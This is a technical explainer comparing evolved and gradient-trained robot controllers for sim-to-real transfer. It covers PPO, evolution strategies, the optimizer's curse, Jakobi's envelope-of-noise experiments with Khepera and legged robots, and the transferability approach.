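# Transfer to Reality and to New Environments: Evolved and Gradient-Trained Controllers Compared

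## How controllers are evolved or trained by gradient, and what the reality gap is

A robot controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Today it is usually a neural network, and reinforcement learning researchers call it a policy. An optimization method runs the robot through many trials and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the robot scores better. Engineers usually run those trials in a physics simulator, since trials on real machines take time, need expert supervision and wear out equipment. The finished controller often performs worse on a real robot, whose motors, sensors and surroundings differ from the simulated ones. This difference is called the reality gap.

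Evolutionary methods test changed copies of a controller and favour those that score well. Gradient methods use backpropagation, which works out how a small change in each weight would change the network's output, and move every weight in the direction that should raise the score. It is hard to tell whether either approach produces controllers that work better outside the simulator, because a fair comparison has to keep the network design, the variety of training conditions and any later adaptation the same for both.

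A simulated trial runs the same way for evolved and gradient-trained controllers. The simulator places the robot in a starting state. At each time step, the controller receives sensor readings and issues a command, the simulator computes what happens next, and a reward function returns a number, for instance the distance the robot moved forward minus a penalty for energy use. The trial ends after a fixed number of steps or when the robot falls. Its score is the sum of the rewards, called fitness in evolutionary robotics and return in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually discounts the sum, multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1.

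### Evolving the weights

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, deliberately used a very simple genetic algorithm, which makes it a good one to learn from. Its population holds N controllers (about 1,000 in their runs), each a complete list of weights $\theta$. One generation has four steps:

1. Every controller runs a full trial and receives a fitness.
2. The T controllers with the highest fitness become parents.
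3. The algorithm picks a parent at random, copies it and adds a small random number to every weight: $\theta' = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ comes from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the size of the mutation. It does this N − 1 times.
4. The best controller passes into the next generation unchanged, a practice known as elitism.

A controller can score well in a single trial by luck, so Such and colleagues ran each of the top ten for 30 more trials before choosing the best. The procedure does not record which of a controller's commands led to its score. Even so, it evolved networks with over four million weights for Atari games and also worked on a simulated walking humanoid.

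An evolution strategy (ES) keeps one central set of weights and moves it. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, described the version now known as OpenAI-ES. For one update it draws n random vectors $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$, runs a trial with the weights $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$ for each, and records the scores $F_i$. Then it moves the centre:

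$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Each random vector pulls the centre in its own direction with a force proportional to its score.

A case with a single weight makes the formula concrete. Suppose the weight is 0.5, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and the two random draws are +1 and −1. The trial at 0.6 scores 10 and the trial at 0.4 scores 6. The sum is 10 − 6 = 4, and dividing by $n\sigma$ = 0.2 gives 20. That is exactly the slope of the score between the two points, a rise of 4 over a distance of 0.2. With $\alpha$ = 0.001 the weight moves up to 0.52. In a network with many thousands of weights the same calculation gives a noisy estimate of the slope in all directions at once. (Strictly, it is the slope of the average score over the cloud of perturbed controllers around $\theta$.)

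Salimans and colleagues refined the method by testing each perturbation together with its mirror image, as in the example, which reduces noise in the estimate. They also replaced raw scores with ranks so that one extreme score could not dominate an update.

### Training by gradient with PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts it among the most popular on-policy methods, which learn from trials the current controller has just run. For given sensor readings, a PPO controller outputs a probability distribution over commands, typically a normal distribution around a preferred command, and draws a command from it at random. These random draws provide the variation that comes from mutation in evolution.

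An update starts by running several copies of the simulated robot for a fixed number of steps. PPO then gives credit to each command, with the help of a second network, the value function V, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given state. The surprise at step t is

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward and $s_t$ the state. If V predicted 50, the command earned 1 and the next state is worth 52 after discounting, the surprise is +3. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ adds up this surprise and the later ones with shrinking weights: $\delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. A positive advantage means that the command turned out better than the controller's usual behaviour in that state.

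Next PPO changes the weights so that commands with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. It tracks the change through the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

which is the probability that the changed controller gives to command $a_t$, divided by the probability that the controller which collected the data gave it. Maximizing the average of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ would be the obvious course, but it leads to excessively large updates. Schulman and colleagues maximize the average of this quantity instead:

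$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

The setting $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the random vectors above) is typically 0.2, so the clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8.

When a command has an advantage of +2 and the ratio has risen to 1.5, the plain term is 3.0 and the clipped term is 2.4. The minimum stays at 2.4 however much further the ratio rises, so there is no incentive to raise the command's probability further. If the ratio has fallen to 0.5, the plain term is 1.0 and the clipped term is 1.6. The minimum is now the plain term, which still increases with the ratio, so the gradient raises the probability again. The two cases are reversed for negative advantages, and in both directions clipping removes the incentive for a large change but does not prevent one.

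PPO makes several passes of gradient ascent over the same batch, then discards it and collects a new one. Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random controller gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no limit on the update. The second average was negative because of a very low score on one task.

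### Where the two methods differ

OpenAI-ES, an evolution strategy, estimates a gradient from scores, as the single-weight example shows, so it does not fit the contrast the literature often draws between evolution and gradients. Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies*, write that evolution strategies neither calculate gradients nor use backpropagation. They are right about backpropagation, but the claim about gradients holds only for gradients worked out analytically, and the survey's table of algorithms mentions the "gradient approximation" in OpenAI-ES. Such and colleagues class ES as a gradient-based method for this reason and reserve "gradient-free" for their genetic algorithm. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Control*, chose to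 compare OpenAI-ES and PPO because they are so alike: both learn from fresh trials, and both feed an estimated gradient to the same optimizer, Adam.

OpenAI-ES and PPO differ in where random variation enters and what receives the credit. OpenAI-ES varies the weights, holds them fixed for a whole trial and gives the trial one score. PPO varies the commands at every step and credits each of them, so a trial of 1,000 steps yields 1,000 advantage estimates. But Salimans and colleagues show that the variance of a plain policy gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps, while the corresponding term for ES does not depend on trial length. PPO and its relatives reduce this variance with discounting and value functions, which can bias the estimate when a command has effects much later.

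By convention, a controller is gradient-trained if its optimizer backpropagates through the network and evolved if it does not, even if the optimizer estimates a gradient.

### The reality gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, though "reality gap" often refers to both. The reality gap is a difference between environments. The same state and command lead to different next states in the simulator and in the world, and the same state produces different sensor readings. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a particular controller's expected return in simulation and in reality. The survey sorts the causes of the reality gap into four groups.

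| Source of the gap | What simulators commonly simplify or omit | Typical symptom on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Flexible links and play in the joints; friction that varies with speed; sagging battery voltage; wear and heat | Slipping grasps, overshoot, too little torque in fast movements |
| Sensing | Lens distortion, missing depth readings, drift; noise that depends on the state and persists over time | Failure to recognize objects or to find the way in a real room |
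| Actuation | Motor lag, dead zones, hidden filters in the motor firmware, current limits | Jerky, delayed or unstable movement |
| System design | Lost or late messages, safety stops, mismatched control frequencies | Freezing, or behaviour that training never covered |

An engineer can correct some of these errors by measurement, for example by weighing a leg or timing a delay. Other errors are built in, because simulators use simplified formulas for contact between surfaces where the full physics would take too long to compute, and even a careful model would get turbulence or loose gravel wrong. A perfect simulator is therefore out of reach, but Aljalbout and colleagues point out that good transfer does not require one. A controller can transfer well despite a large reality gap if its behaviour does not depend on the details the simulator gets wrong.

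The most useful figure for comparing optimizers is the transfer drop, which is performance in training conditions minus performance in deployment conditions. Unlike the survey's absolute difference, it shows whether performance fell or rose. The drop is misleading unless it is reported with real performance. A robot that does not move has almost no drop, and a controller that loses a third of a very high score may still be the best one available.

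### Four kinds of test

The new conditions in a transfer test may be the real robot, or a later change such as a broken leg, a heavier load or an unfamiliar floor. Papers describe success in all these cases as robustness or generalization, but the experiments differ in how much the method can learn from the new conditions before the test.

- Zero-shot transfer. The controller runs exactly as training left it, and nobody chooses among controllers after the change. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a ball-balancing plate and a pole on a cart entirely in simulators with randomly drawn physical properties (domain randomization), then ran them on the real devices with no further training.
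- Choice among stored controllers. The search leaves behind a repertoire of controllers that behave differently. After the change the robot tries some of them and keeps the one that works best. No weight changes, but the choice rests on trials in the new conditions.
- Adaptation during use. The controller alters its behaviour as it runs, through a mechanism that training put in place. Aljalbout and colleagues cite rapid motor adaptation, in which a trained encoder network infers a compact description of the environment's dynamics and the controller adjusts its commands to fit.
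- Retraining. The optimizer runs again with information from the new conditions. The survey's recipe for transfer ends this way, with an adjustment of the simulator to real performance and another round of training. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) automates the loop: the method measures the return on the real system, uses it to shift the range of simulated properties, and trains the controller again.

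Comparing a legged robot that recovers from damage by searching a repertoire with a PPO controller that fails zero-shot on the same damage reveals little about evolution or PPO, because only the first robot gets trials after the damage. Controllers from either method can be tested either way. An engineer can store a hundred gradient-trained controllers to search after damage, or deploy a single evolved controller and leave it unchanged.

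### Why optimization widens the gap

Even random errors in a simulator can do systematic harm. They cause it to overrate some controllers and underrate others, and optimization selects the controllers with high scores, among which overrated ones are common. More generally, the estimated value of whichever option looks best is too high on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments in randomized experiments, traces this result to Smith and Winkler, who named it the optimizer's curse in 2006.

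To estimate the size of the effect, suppose each candidate's simulated score is its true skill plus a simulator error, and that both vary across candidates as independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1). The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average, so the highest simulated score among 100 candidates averages about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55.

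How much of that is skill? *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned substitute for human judgement, gives the formula for this situation. With skill X, error Z, both of mean zero, and a simulated score of x,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{score} = x] = x\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

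With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected score in reality is 1.77, and the other half of its simulated score was error.

| Candidates compared | Winner's score in simulation | Winner's score in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

In this model, more search improves the real robot's performance but also increases the drop, from about 1.8 with 100 candidates to 2.7 with 10,000. An experimenter who looked only at the drop would wrongly conclude that the longer search had made the real robot worse. A better simulator improves real performance and reduces the drop. If the errors have half the standard deviation of the skills, the fraction rises to 0.8, and the best of 100 candidates scores 2.80 in simulation and 2.24 in reality.

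Repeated simulated trials do not solve the problem. The 30 extra trials that Such and colleagues gave their leading candidates average out luck within the simulator, but any error in the simulated friction would be present in all 30.

The example speaks of picking a winner from a pool, which resembles a genetic algorithm more than it resembles PPO. The logic carries over all the same. Simulated performance equals real performance plus an error that depends on the weights, so the slope of simulated performance is the slope of the real one plus the slope of the error. Any method that climbs the first climbs both of its parts, whether it finds the slope by backpropagation or from the scores of perturbed copies. Muratore and colleagues make the same point about optimization methods in general and call the result the simulation optimization bias. For a controller trained on n randomly drawn simulators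 they define it as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

where $\hat{J}_n$ is the average return over the n simulators and $J$ the return in one of them. The first term cannot be smaller than the second, because it lets the controller fit the particular simulators that the draw happened to produce. The bias shrinks as n grows. Errors that all the drawn simulators share remain, however many there are. Muratore and colleagues describe the effect as overfitting, a word that swarm-robotics researchers also use for their own losses on real robots.

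The reassuring part of the example, that real skill keeps rising, depends on its assumptions more than the drop does. Independence is the first to doubt. A controller that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the contact model is probably not a good walker, so large errors may go with low skill. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case of correlated normal quantities. If a is the variance of skill, b the variance of error and c their covariance, the expected skill of candidates above a high score m approaches

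$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;m$$

If skill varies more than error, a + c is positive whatever the correlation between them, and stricter selection still improves performance in reality. If error varies more than skill and the two have a strong enough negative correlation, a + c is negative, and the highest-scoring candidates perform worse than average in reality.

The normal distribution also matters because it makes huge errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect of this kind for normal errors, but a possibly strong one for errors with heavier tails, where extreme values are far more common. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example with heavy-tailed errors that are largest where the true value is lowest. In that example, the expected true value falls towards its minimum as selection gets stronger. A reversal also occurred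 in the language-model experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where true quality rose and then fell as optimization continued. Independent normal errors could not have produced this. Simulators plausibly have heavy-tailed errors too, since a physics bug that throws a robot across the room can score higher than any gait that doesn't exploit the bug.

Errors can also be larger for some candidates than for others. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* that when the estimates of different options carry different amounts of normally distributed noise, choosing the highest estimate can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule. A leaping gait is harder to simulate than a slow, steady one, so an optimizer that selects by score alone will tend to favour the leaping gait partly because the simulator is less accurate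 for it.

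## Adding noise to simulations for evolved controllers

An optimizer can exploit a simulator error only if the error recurs across trials. If the simulated friction, lighting or sensor readings change at random, a controller that depends on one value scores well in some trials and badly in others, so its average score falls. Evolutionary roboticists at the University of Sussex developed this idea in the 1990s, first by adding realistic noise to an accurate simulator and later by randomizing a deliberately crude one.

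### How much noise to add

In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs which worked on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether careful measurement and the right amount of noise could prevent this. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across. Its eight infrared sensors detect nearby objects and also measure ambient light.

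They described the robot and its surroundings in two dimensions with equations from elementary physics, then measured the real Khepera to set the constants. For an infrared sensor, the simulator sends out ten rays over an arc of 180° and computes the reading as

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \cos\varphi_i\left(\frac{a}{d_i^2} + b\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance along ray i to the nearest object and $\varphi_i$ the angle at which the ray leaves the sensor. The measurements gave a = 3515 and b = −91.4. Nearby objects therefore produce strong readings, and rays near the edge of the arc count for little.

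The robot's first task was to keep moving without hitting anything in a 50 cm square arena with four cardboard cylinders. The fitness was $V(1-\sqrt{D})$, where V measures wheel speed and D measures the net difference between the two wheels over the trial. Left and right turns cancel out in D, so a robot that always turned the same way lost fitness. The second task was to drive to a desk lamp from the far end of a larger arena, and fitness was higher the closer the robot stayed to the lamp.

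Jakobi and colleagues evolved small recurrent networks (networks with feedback connections) at three noise levels: none, the level they had observed on the real robot, and double that level. They made five runs for each combination of task and noise level, 30 in all. Each run had a population of 64 and 1,000 fitness evaluations, and each evaluation averaged two 20-second trials. They then scored each evolved controller out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation, and again out of ten for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulated one.

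| Task | Noise in simulation | Quality in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | As observed | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | As observed | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Over both tasks, the match averages 7.9 with observed noise, 5.9 with no noise and 6.1 with double noise. With ten marks per noise level, observed noise leads no noise by about 3 standard errors and double noise by about 2.6, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Bias is harder to rule out, because the people who built the simulator also gave the marks.

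One controller evolved without noise turned exactly 90° at each wall, so it circled the simulated room indefinitely and scored highly. On the real Khepera, its turns varied slightly. The robot could not settle into the circuit, and because its network was blind on one side, it ran into things.

Too much noise did harm because a controller could come to depend on it. A light seeker that evolved with double noise used two sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors were only just lit, and their readings were too low to drive the wheels together. In simulation, the heavy noise occasionally pushed both readings up, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were not noisy enough for this, so the real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Its match score was 2, the lowest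 of all 30.

Noise also affected the quality of behaviour within the simulator. Without noise, evolution produced hit-or-miss strategies, which did very well from some starting positions and very badly from others, and two trials were too few to reveal this. With double the observed noise, the same controller could get very different scores in two evaluations, so selection favoured controllers that had been lucky. The observed noise level was the best compromise, though Jakobi and colleagues considered it a coincidence that this level also gave the best match with reality.

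### More accurate sensor models

One way to make simulated noise resemble real noise is to take it from the robot. *Evolving mobile robots in simulated and real environments* (Miglino, Lund and Nolfi, 1995) advised building the simulator from samples that the robot collects through its sensors and motors. It also reported that a "conservative" form of noise narrows the remaining performance gap, and that a few more generations of evolution on the real robot can remove what is left of the gap. *Evolutionary Robotics*, a survey of work from the 1990s by Meyer, Husbands and Harvey, reports that this approach produced an obstacle-avoidance network with no hidden units, which evolved in simulation and also worked on a real Khepera.

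Recordings capture the quirks of individual sensors, which Jakobi and colleagues left out of their equations, but cover only the objects and positions that somebody recorded. Controllers evolved in an earlier simulator based on samples, by Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi, had transferred poorly until evolution continued on the real robot. Jakobi and colleagues suspected that the samples were too far apart and too few at each point. They preferred to fit continuous equations to large amounts of data, which takes more computation but gives predictions for new surroundings. They did not compare a sampled simulator with their own, so their experiments don't show which is better.

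Both kinds of simulator can go wrong if they treat each sensor's noise as independent. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, placed two light sensors an inch apart, with separate batteries and circuit boards, and recorded them for a minute. With a lamp one foot away their readings had a correlation of only 5%. At two feet the correlation was 85%, and in a room with the shades drawn and the lights off it was 98%. Meeden therefore split the simulated noise into a part that a group of sensors shares and a part that each sensor has to itself:

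$$s_n = b_n + u + e_n$$

$b_n$ is the noise-free reading of sensor n, $u$ is a random number drawn once for the whole group, and $e_n$ is a random number drawn for that sensor alone. The correlation between two simulated sensors was 96% with 8% shared and 2% independent noise, and 14% with 2% shared and 8% independent noise.

To see whether this mattered, Meeden evolved networks to keep a Khepera facing a light despite random disturbances that turned it away, with ten repetitions for each noise model. Performance fell sharply on the real robot under both models, and the fall was larger with independent noise, but not significantly. The difference became significant only after further evolution on the real robot, and only for networks that had started with 5% noise. Those that had started with correlated (partly shared) noise scored 0.795, compared with 0.763 for independent noise. With 10%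 noise, the two models gave similar results. The experiment therefore supports correlated noise as a starting point for retraining, but does not show whether it improves zero-shot transfer.

Meeden also concluded from earlier studies, including the Sussex one, that too much noise is better than too little. The Sussex results do not clearly support this. Compared with no noise, double noise gave a better match on obstacle avoidance but a slightly worse one on light seeking.

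### The radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis

Matarić and Cliff argued in 1996 that accurate simulators of complex robots would run so slowly, or take so long to build, that they would save no time over evolving controllers on the real robot. Evolution on real robots was already slow, and one group had needed 65 hours to evolve collision-free driving on a Khepera. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, answered that most of a simulator does not have to be accurate.

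Jakobi began by changing the test for crossing the reality gap. In 1995 he and his colleagues had asked whether the real robot behaved like the simulated one. Now a controller passed if it reliably did its task in reality, however it did it, so the test measured performance in deployment rather than the transfer drop. A controller can pass the new test but fail the old one. Jakobi and colleagues had listed a Lego robot by Miglino and others among the poor transfers because its real behaviour differed so much from the simulation, but Meyer and colleagues report that its controllers were still efficient in the real world.

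Jakobi divides a simulator into two parts. The base set consists of the interactions between robot and environment on which the designer wants the behaviour to rest, such as the way the wheels respond to motor commands. Jakobi uses the term "implementation aspect" for everything else that the program needs to run but that has no basis in reality. A single sensor reading can involve both. Suppose a camera pixel pointed at a black wall always returns a value between 0 and 13. That range can belong to the base set, but whether the program always picks 7 or picks a new number at every step is an implementation aspect, and a controller could come to depend on it.

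Suppose for a moment that the model of the base set is perfect. A controller that depends on the base set and nothing else (Jakobi's term is "base set exclusive") would then find no difference in reality that affects it. Real models contain errors, so the controller must also tolerate the errors in the base set, which makes it "base set robust". A controller with both properties will transfer. The hypothesis is that a designer can force evolution to produce such controllers in three steps:

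1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the behaviour and build a simulation that includes a model of it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect from trial to trial, so widely that a controller which depends on any of them cannot score well every time.
3. Vary the base set from trial to trial as well, by enough to cover the likely mismatch with reality, but not by so much that no good controller evolves.

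Fitness has to be an average over several trials, so that selection favours controllers that do well in all of them. Jakobi calls such controllers reliably fit.

The variation has to come between trials because the 1995 light seeker's simulator had twice the real noise in every trial, so the network could rely on that noise. If the noise level changes from one trial to the next, a controller that needs heavy noise fails in trials with little noise. Ordinary sensor noise within a trial stays in the simulator as part of the base set.

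Because these steps don't require realism, a fast and crude "minimal simulation" with enough variation should work as well as an elaborate one, provided that reliably fit controllers still evolve in it.

### A T-maze made of two corridors

Jakobi's worked example is a memory task for the Khepera. The robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on its left or right, and must turn towards the light's side at the T-junction. His simulation contained no T-maze, because a Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm. Almost everywhere in the maze, they return the same readings as in an endless straight corridor, which is easy to model.

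Each trial had two phases. The simulated robot first drove down a corridor and passed the light. After a set distance, the program moved it to the middle of a second corridor and rotated it by 90°, so that it faced a wall with open space on either side, as it would at a real junction. The simulation had a continuous wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable.

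The base set had three members: how the robot moves in response to motor commands, how the infrared sensors respond to corridor walls, and how the light sensors respond to a bright light. Their models were rough. The movement model ignored momentum. For the infrared sensors Jakobi shortened the distance to the wall, because a real sensor also picks up nearer parts of the wall to either side of its line of sight. The technical report that preceded the article, *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (March 1997), gives the correction for a robot in the middle of a 20 cm corridor:

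$$w = 10 + \frac{d-10}{3}$$

A wall 16 cm away along the sensor's line counts as 12 cm away. Jakobi chose the number 3 more or less arbitrarily, without accurate measurement. The simulator drew new values for the following at the start of every trial.

| What varied | Part of the simulation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the light | Implementation | Left or right |
| Width of the corridors | Implementation | 13 to 23 cm |
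| Starting direction | Implementation | Up to 22.5° off straight ahead |
| Length of the lit stretch | Implementation | 2 to 12 cm |
| Length of the first corridor | Implementation | 40 to 60 cm |
| Readings from the wall behind the robot at the junction | Implementation | Maximum, low or random |
| Constant error in wheel speed | Base set | Up to 1 cm per second either way |
| Corrected distance beyond which an infrared sensor reads zero | Base set | 7.1 to 10.1 cm |
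| Corrected distance below which it reads its maximum | Base set | 4.1 to 6.1 cm |

The error in wheel speed made the robot curve when it should have gone straight, and the curve was different in every trial. A controller that drove for a fixed time without using its sensors would hit the wall in many trials, while one that kept correcting its course from the infrared readings could succeed in all of them.

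Each controller's fitness was its average score over ten 15-second trials, with points for distance travelled and a bonus of 100 for the correct turn. Good networks of ten neurons evolved within about 1,000 generations. The evolution took four hours on a workstation and would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot.

Jakobi then ran one typical network on a real Khepera, 20 times in each of three mazes, and it turned the right way in all 60 trials. One maze had corridors 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation, so those 20 trials tested the controller outside its training range. With 60 successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, and the trials covered only one evolved network.

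### A robot with a camera and a robot with eight legs

The Sussex gantry robot hangs from a frame above a black arena and moves like a small wheeled robot with a camera on top. Its task was to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square. In 1994 Harvey, Husbands and Cliff evolved controllers for this task directly on the hardware in about 36 hours. The controllers were roughly 80% reliable, and only under certain lighting. When the laboratory hung flashing lamps above the arena, they failed completely.

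Under the disco lights, a pixel's brightness was predictable only to within a range. On a scale from 0 to 15, pixels pointed at the black wall stayed between 0 and 13, and pixels pointed at a white shape were at 14 or 15. Jakobi's base set contained only these ranges and the way the robot moves. Within each range, the simulator let pixel values flicker over time in some trials, change only as the robot turned in others, and stay constant in the rest. Pixels pointed at the floor or ceiling could take any value, so no reliable controller could use them.

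He also varied the base set to account for the real machine's faults. The gantry's mirror was warped and misaligned, so the simulator tilted the view by a random 1 to 8 degrees and moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm. The drive slipped and jammed, so the simulator drew new values for momentum and wheel-speed error for each trial.

Evolution took nearly 6,000 generations and about 12 hours; it would have taken more than three years on the robot. Under the full disco lights, one evolved network reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials when the triangle was on the right and in 97 of 100 when it was on the left. All three failures on the left began at the starting position furthest from the triangle, where the robot missed it on its first turn and ran out of time. One of the two failures on the right happened while Jakobi's body was blocking the lamps.

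This result was far better than evolution on the hardware had achieved, but Jakobi had changed more than the simulator. He first tried the network design and genetic algorithm from 1994 in his new simulation, then replaced both after repeated runs produced no reliable controller. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the new networks. He also reports no runs of either simulation without the random variation, so the experiments do not measure how much it contributed.

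Legged robots are harder to simulate. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi (1998) used one about 30 cm long, with eight legs and sixteen motors. Its legs can collide, its belly can drag and its feet can pull against each other, and these effects are difficult to compute. But a robot that walks well does none of these things, so the simulation has to be accurate only for good walking, provided that it gives bad walking a low score.

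The model of forward speed is a good example. For each leg, the simulator takes the distance by which the leg's stroke would push the body forwards or backwards and multiplies it by a factor between 0 (leg fully raised) and 1 (fully lowered). Then it adds up the four legs on each side. Say two low legs with a factor of 0.8 each push the body forwards by 0.1, while two raised legs with a factor of 0.2 swing the other way by the same amount. The side moves by

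$$0.08 + 0.08 - 0.02 - 0.02 = 0.12$$

This is physically wrong, since a leg in the air does not hold the body back. But the penalty favors networks that lift the returning legs higher, and it disappears once those legs are fully raised. The model is then close to how a real robot walks.

Jakobi broke the behaviour into four responses and did not simulate a room with obstacles either. The robot had to walk forwards when nothing was near, turn right for an object on the left, turn left for an object on the right, and back away after a bump. The simulator set the sensors to each situation in random order and checked how the robot moved. Jakobi reports "perfect transference to reality" for the evolved controllers, with the robot walking smoothly in a straight line, turning away from obstacles and backing off when it touched something. Meyer and colleagues list one more success from a minimal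 simulation, a Khepera with a simple camera that found a ball and pushed it into a goal as well in reality as in simulation.

### What the argument assumes

The two conditions are sufficient almost by definition. A controller is base set robust if it copes with the differences between the modelled base set and the real one, and Jakobi admits that he can say little more about what this robustness consists of. But the claim that random variation produces it could be false. In the technical report, he wrote that reliably fit controllers were "guaranteed" to cross the gap. In the journal article, he says instead that the method forces them to meet the conditions, and he presents the hypothesis as a methodology to judge by its usefulness, not a statement that one experiment could refute. This retreat is reasonable, but it makes it easy to excuse any failure on the robot by saying that the variation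 was too narrow.

How wide the noise range should be depends on what the designer knows. Jakobi assumes that people who build a simulator have some idea of how inaccurate it is. He considers finding the implementation aspects the hardest part of step 2, since many are accidental by-products of programming. An aspect that nobody notices stays the same in every trial, so a controller can rely on it, as with the shared errors in Muratore and colleagues' analysis. Later work on robot swarms found large performance losses on real robots even though the simulators included noise.

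The argument also applies only to controllers that are reliably fit, and there may be none. Each added variation makes the task harder, and the failure of the 1994 networks in the gantry simulation shows that a network design can reach its limit. Reliability is also hard to establish, because a controller that fails in 5% of conditions still has about a 60% chance of passing ten random trials in a row. The T-maze algorithm reduced this problem by retesting both parents whenever they produced offspring.

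This reasoning applies to any optimizer that favours a high average score over varied trials, not just evolution. Domain randomization is the later counterpart for gradient-trained controllers. Within evolutionary robotics, the noise-based method became a baseline for the transferability approach, which runs some trials on the real robot during the search.

A designer who chooses the base set also rules out solutions that nobody thought of. Meeden saw this as a drawback of minimal simulations, and Jakobi agreed that they prevent evolution from using whatever features of the real world happen to be useful. Miglino and colleagues recommended using samples recorded by the robot, which require no such choice and can preserve regularities that the designer has overlooked. But some regularities hold only in a particular room at a particular time. The 1994 gantry controllers evolved on the real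 robot, and so without simulator error, but they stopped working when someone opened the blinds.

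## Using trials on the real robot to select and adapt evolved controllers

Trials on the real robot can expose errors in features of the simulator that nobody thought to vary, but running thousands of evaluations on hardware is rarely practical. Evolutionary roboticists have therefore kept most of the search in simulation and used a small number of real trials to identify which simulated controllers to distrust, to correct the simulator, or to choose a working controller from a set evolved in advance.

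### Predicting which controllers will transfer

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux introduced the transferability approach in 2013. They argued that optimizing fitness in simulation conflicts with transfer to the real robot, because optimization exploits the simulator's errors. Their approach measures the mismatch between simulation and reality on the robot and steers evolution away from it, whereas Jakobi's method hides the simulator's errors in noise.

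The method needs a simulator, the real robot and a measure of disparity, meaning how differently one controller behaves in the two. For a walking robot, this could be the distance between the simulated and real paths. The search repeats four steps:

1. Every controller in the population runs in simulation and receives a fitness.
2. From time to time, one controller also runs on the real robot, which gives its true disparity.
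3. A surrogate model, a cheap formula fitted to the disparities measured so far, predicts the disparity of all the other controllers. It assumes that controllers with similar simulated behaviour have similar disparities.
4. Selection favours high fitness and low predicted disparity.

The algorithm looks for the Pareto front, the set of controllers that no other controller matches or beats on both objectives, rather than adding the two objectives into one score. Suppose controller A walks 1.0 m in simulation with a predicted disparity of 0.6 m, B walks 0.7 m with 0.1 m, and C walks 0.6 m with 0.3 m. B is better than C on both objectives, so C drops out, while A and B stay on the front. The designer then has to choose between them. If the whole disparity turned out to be lost distance, A would walk 0.4 m in reality and B 0.6 m.

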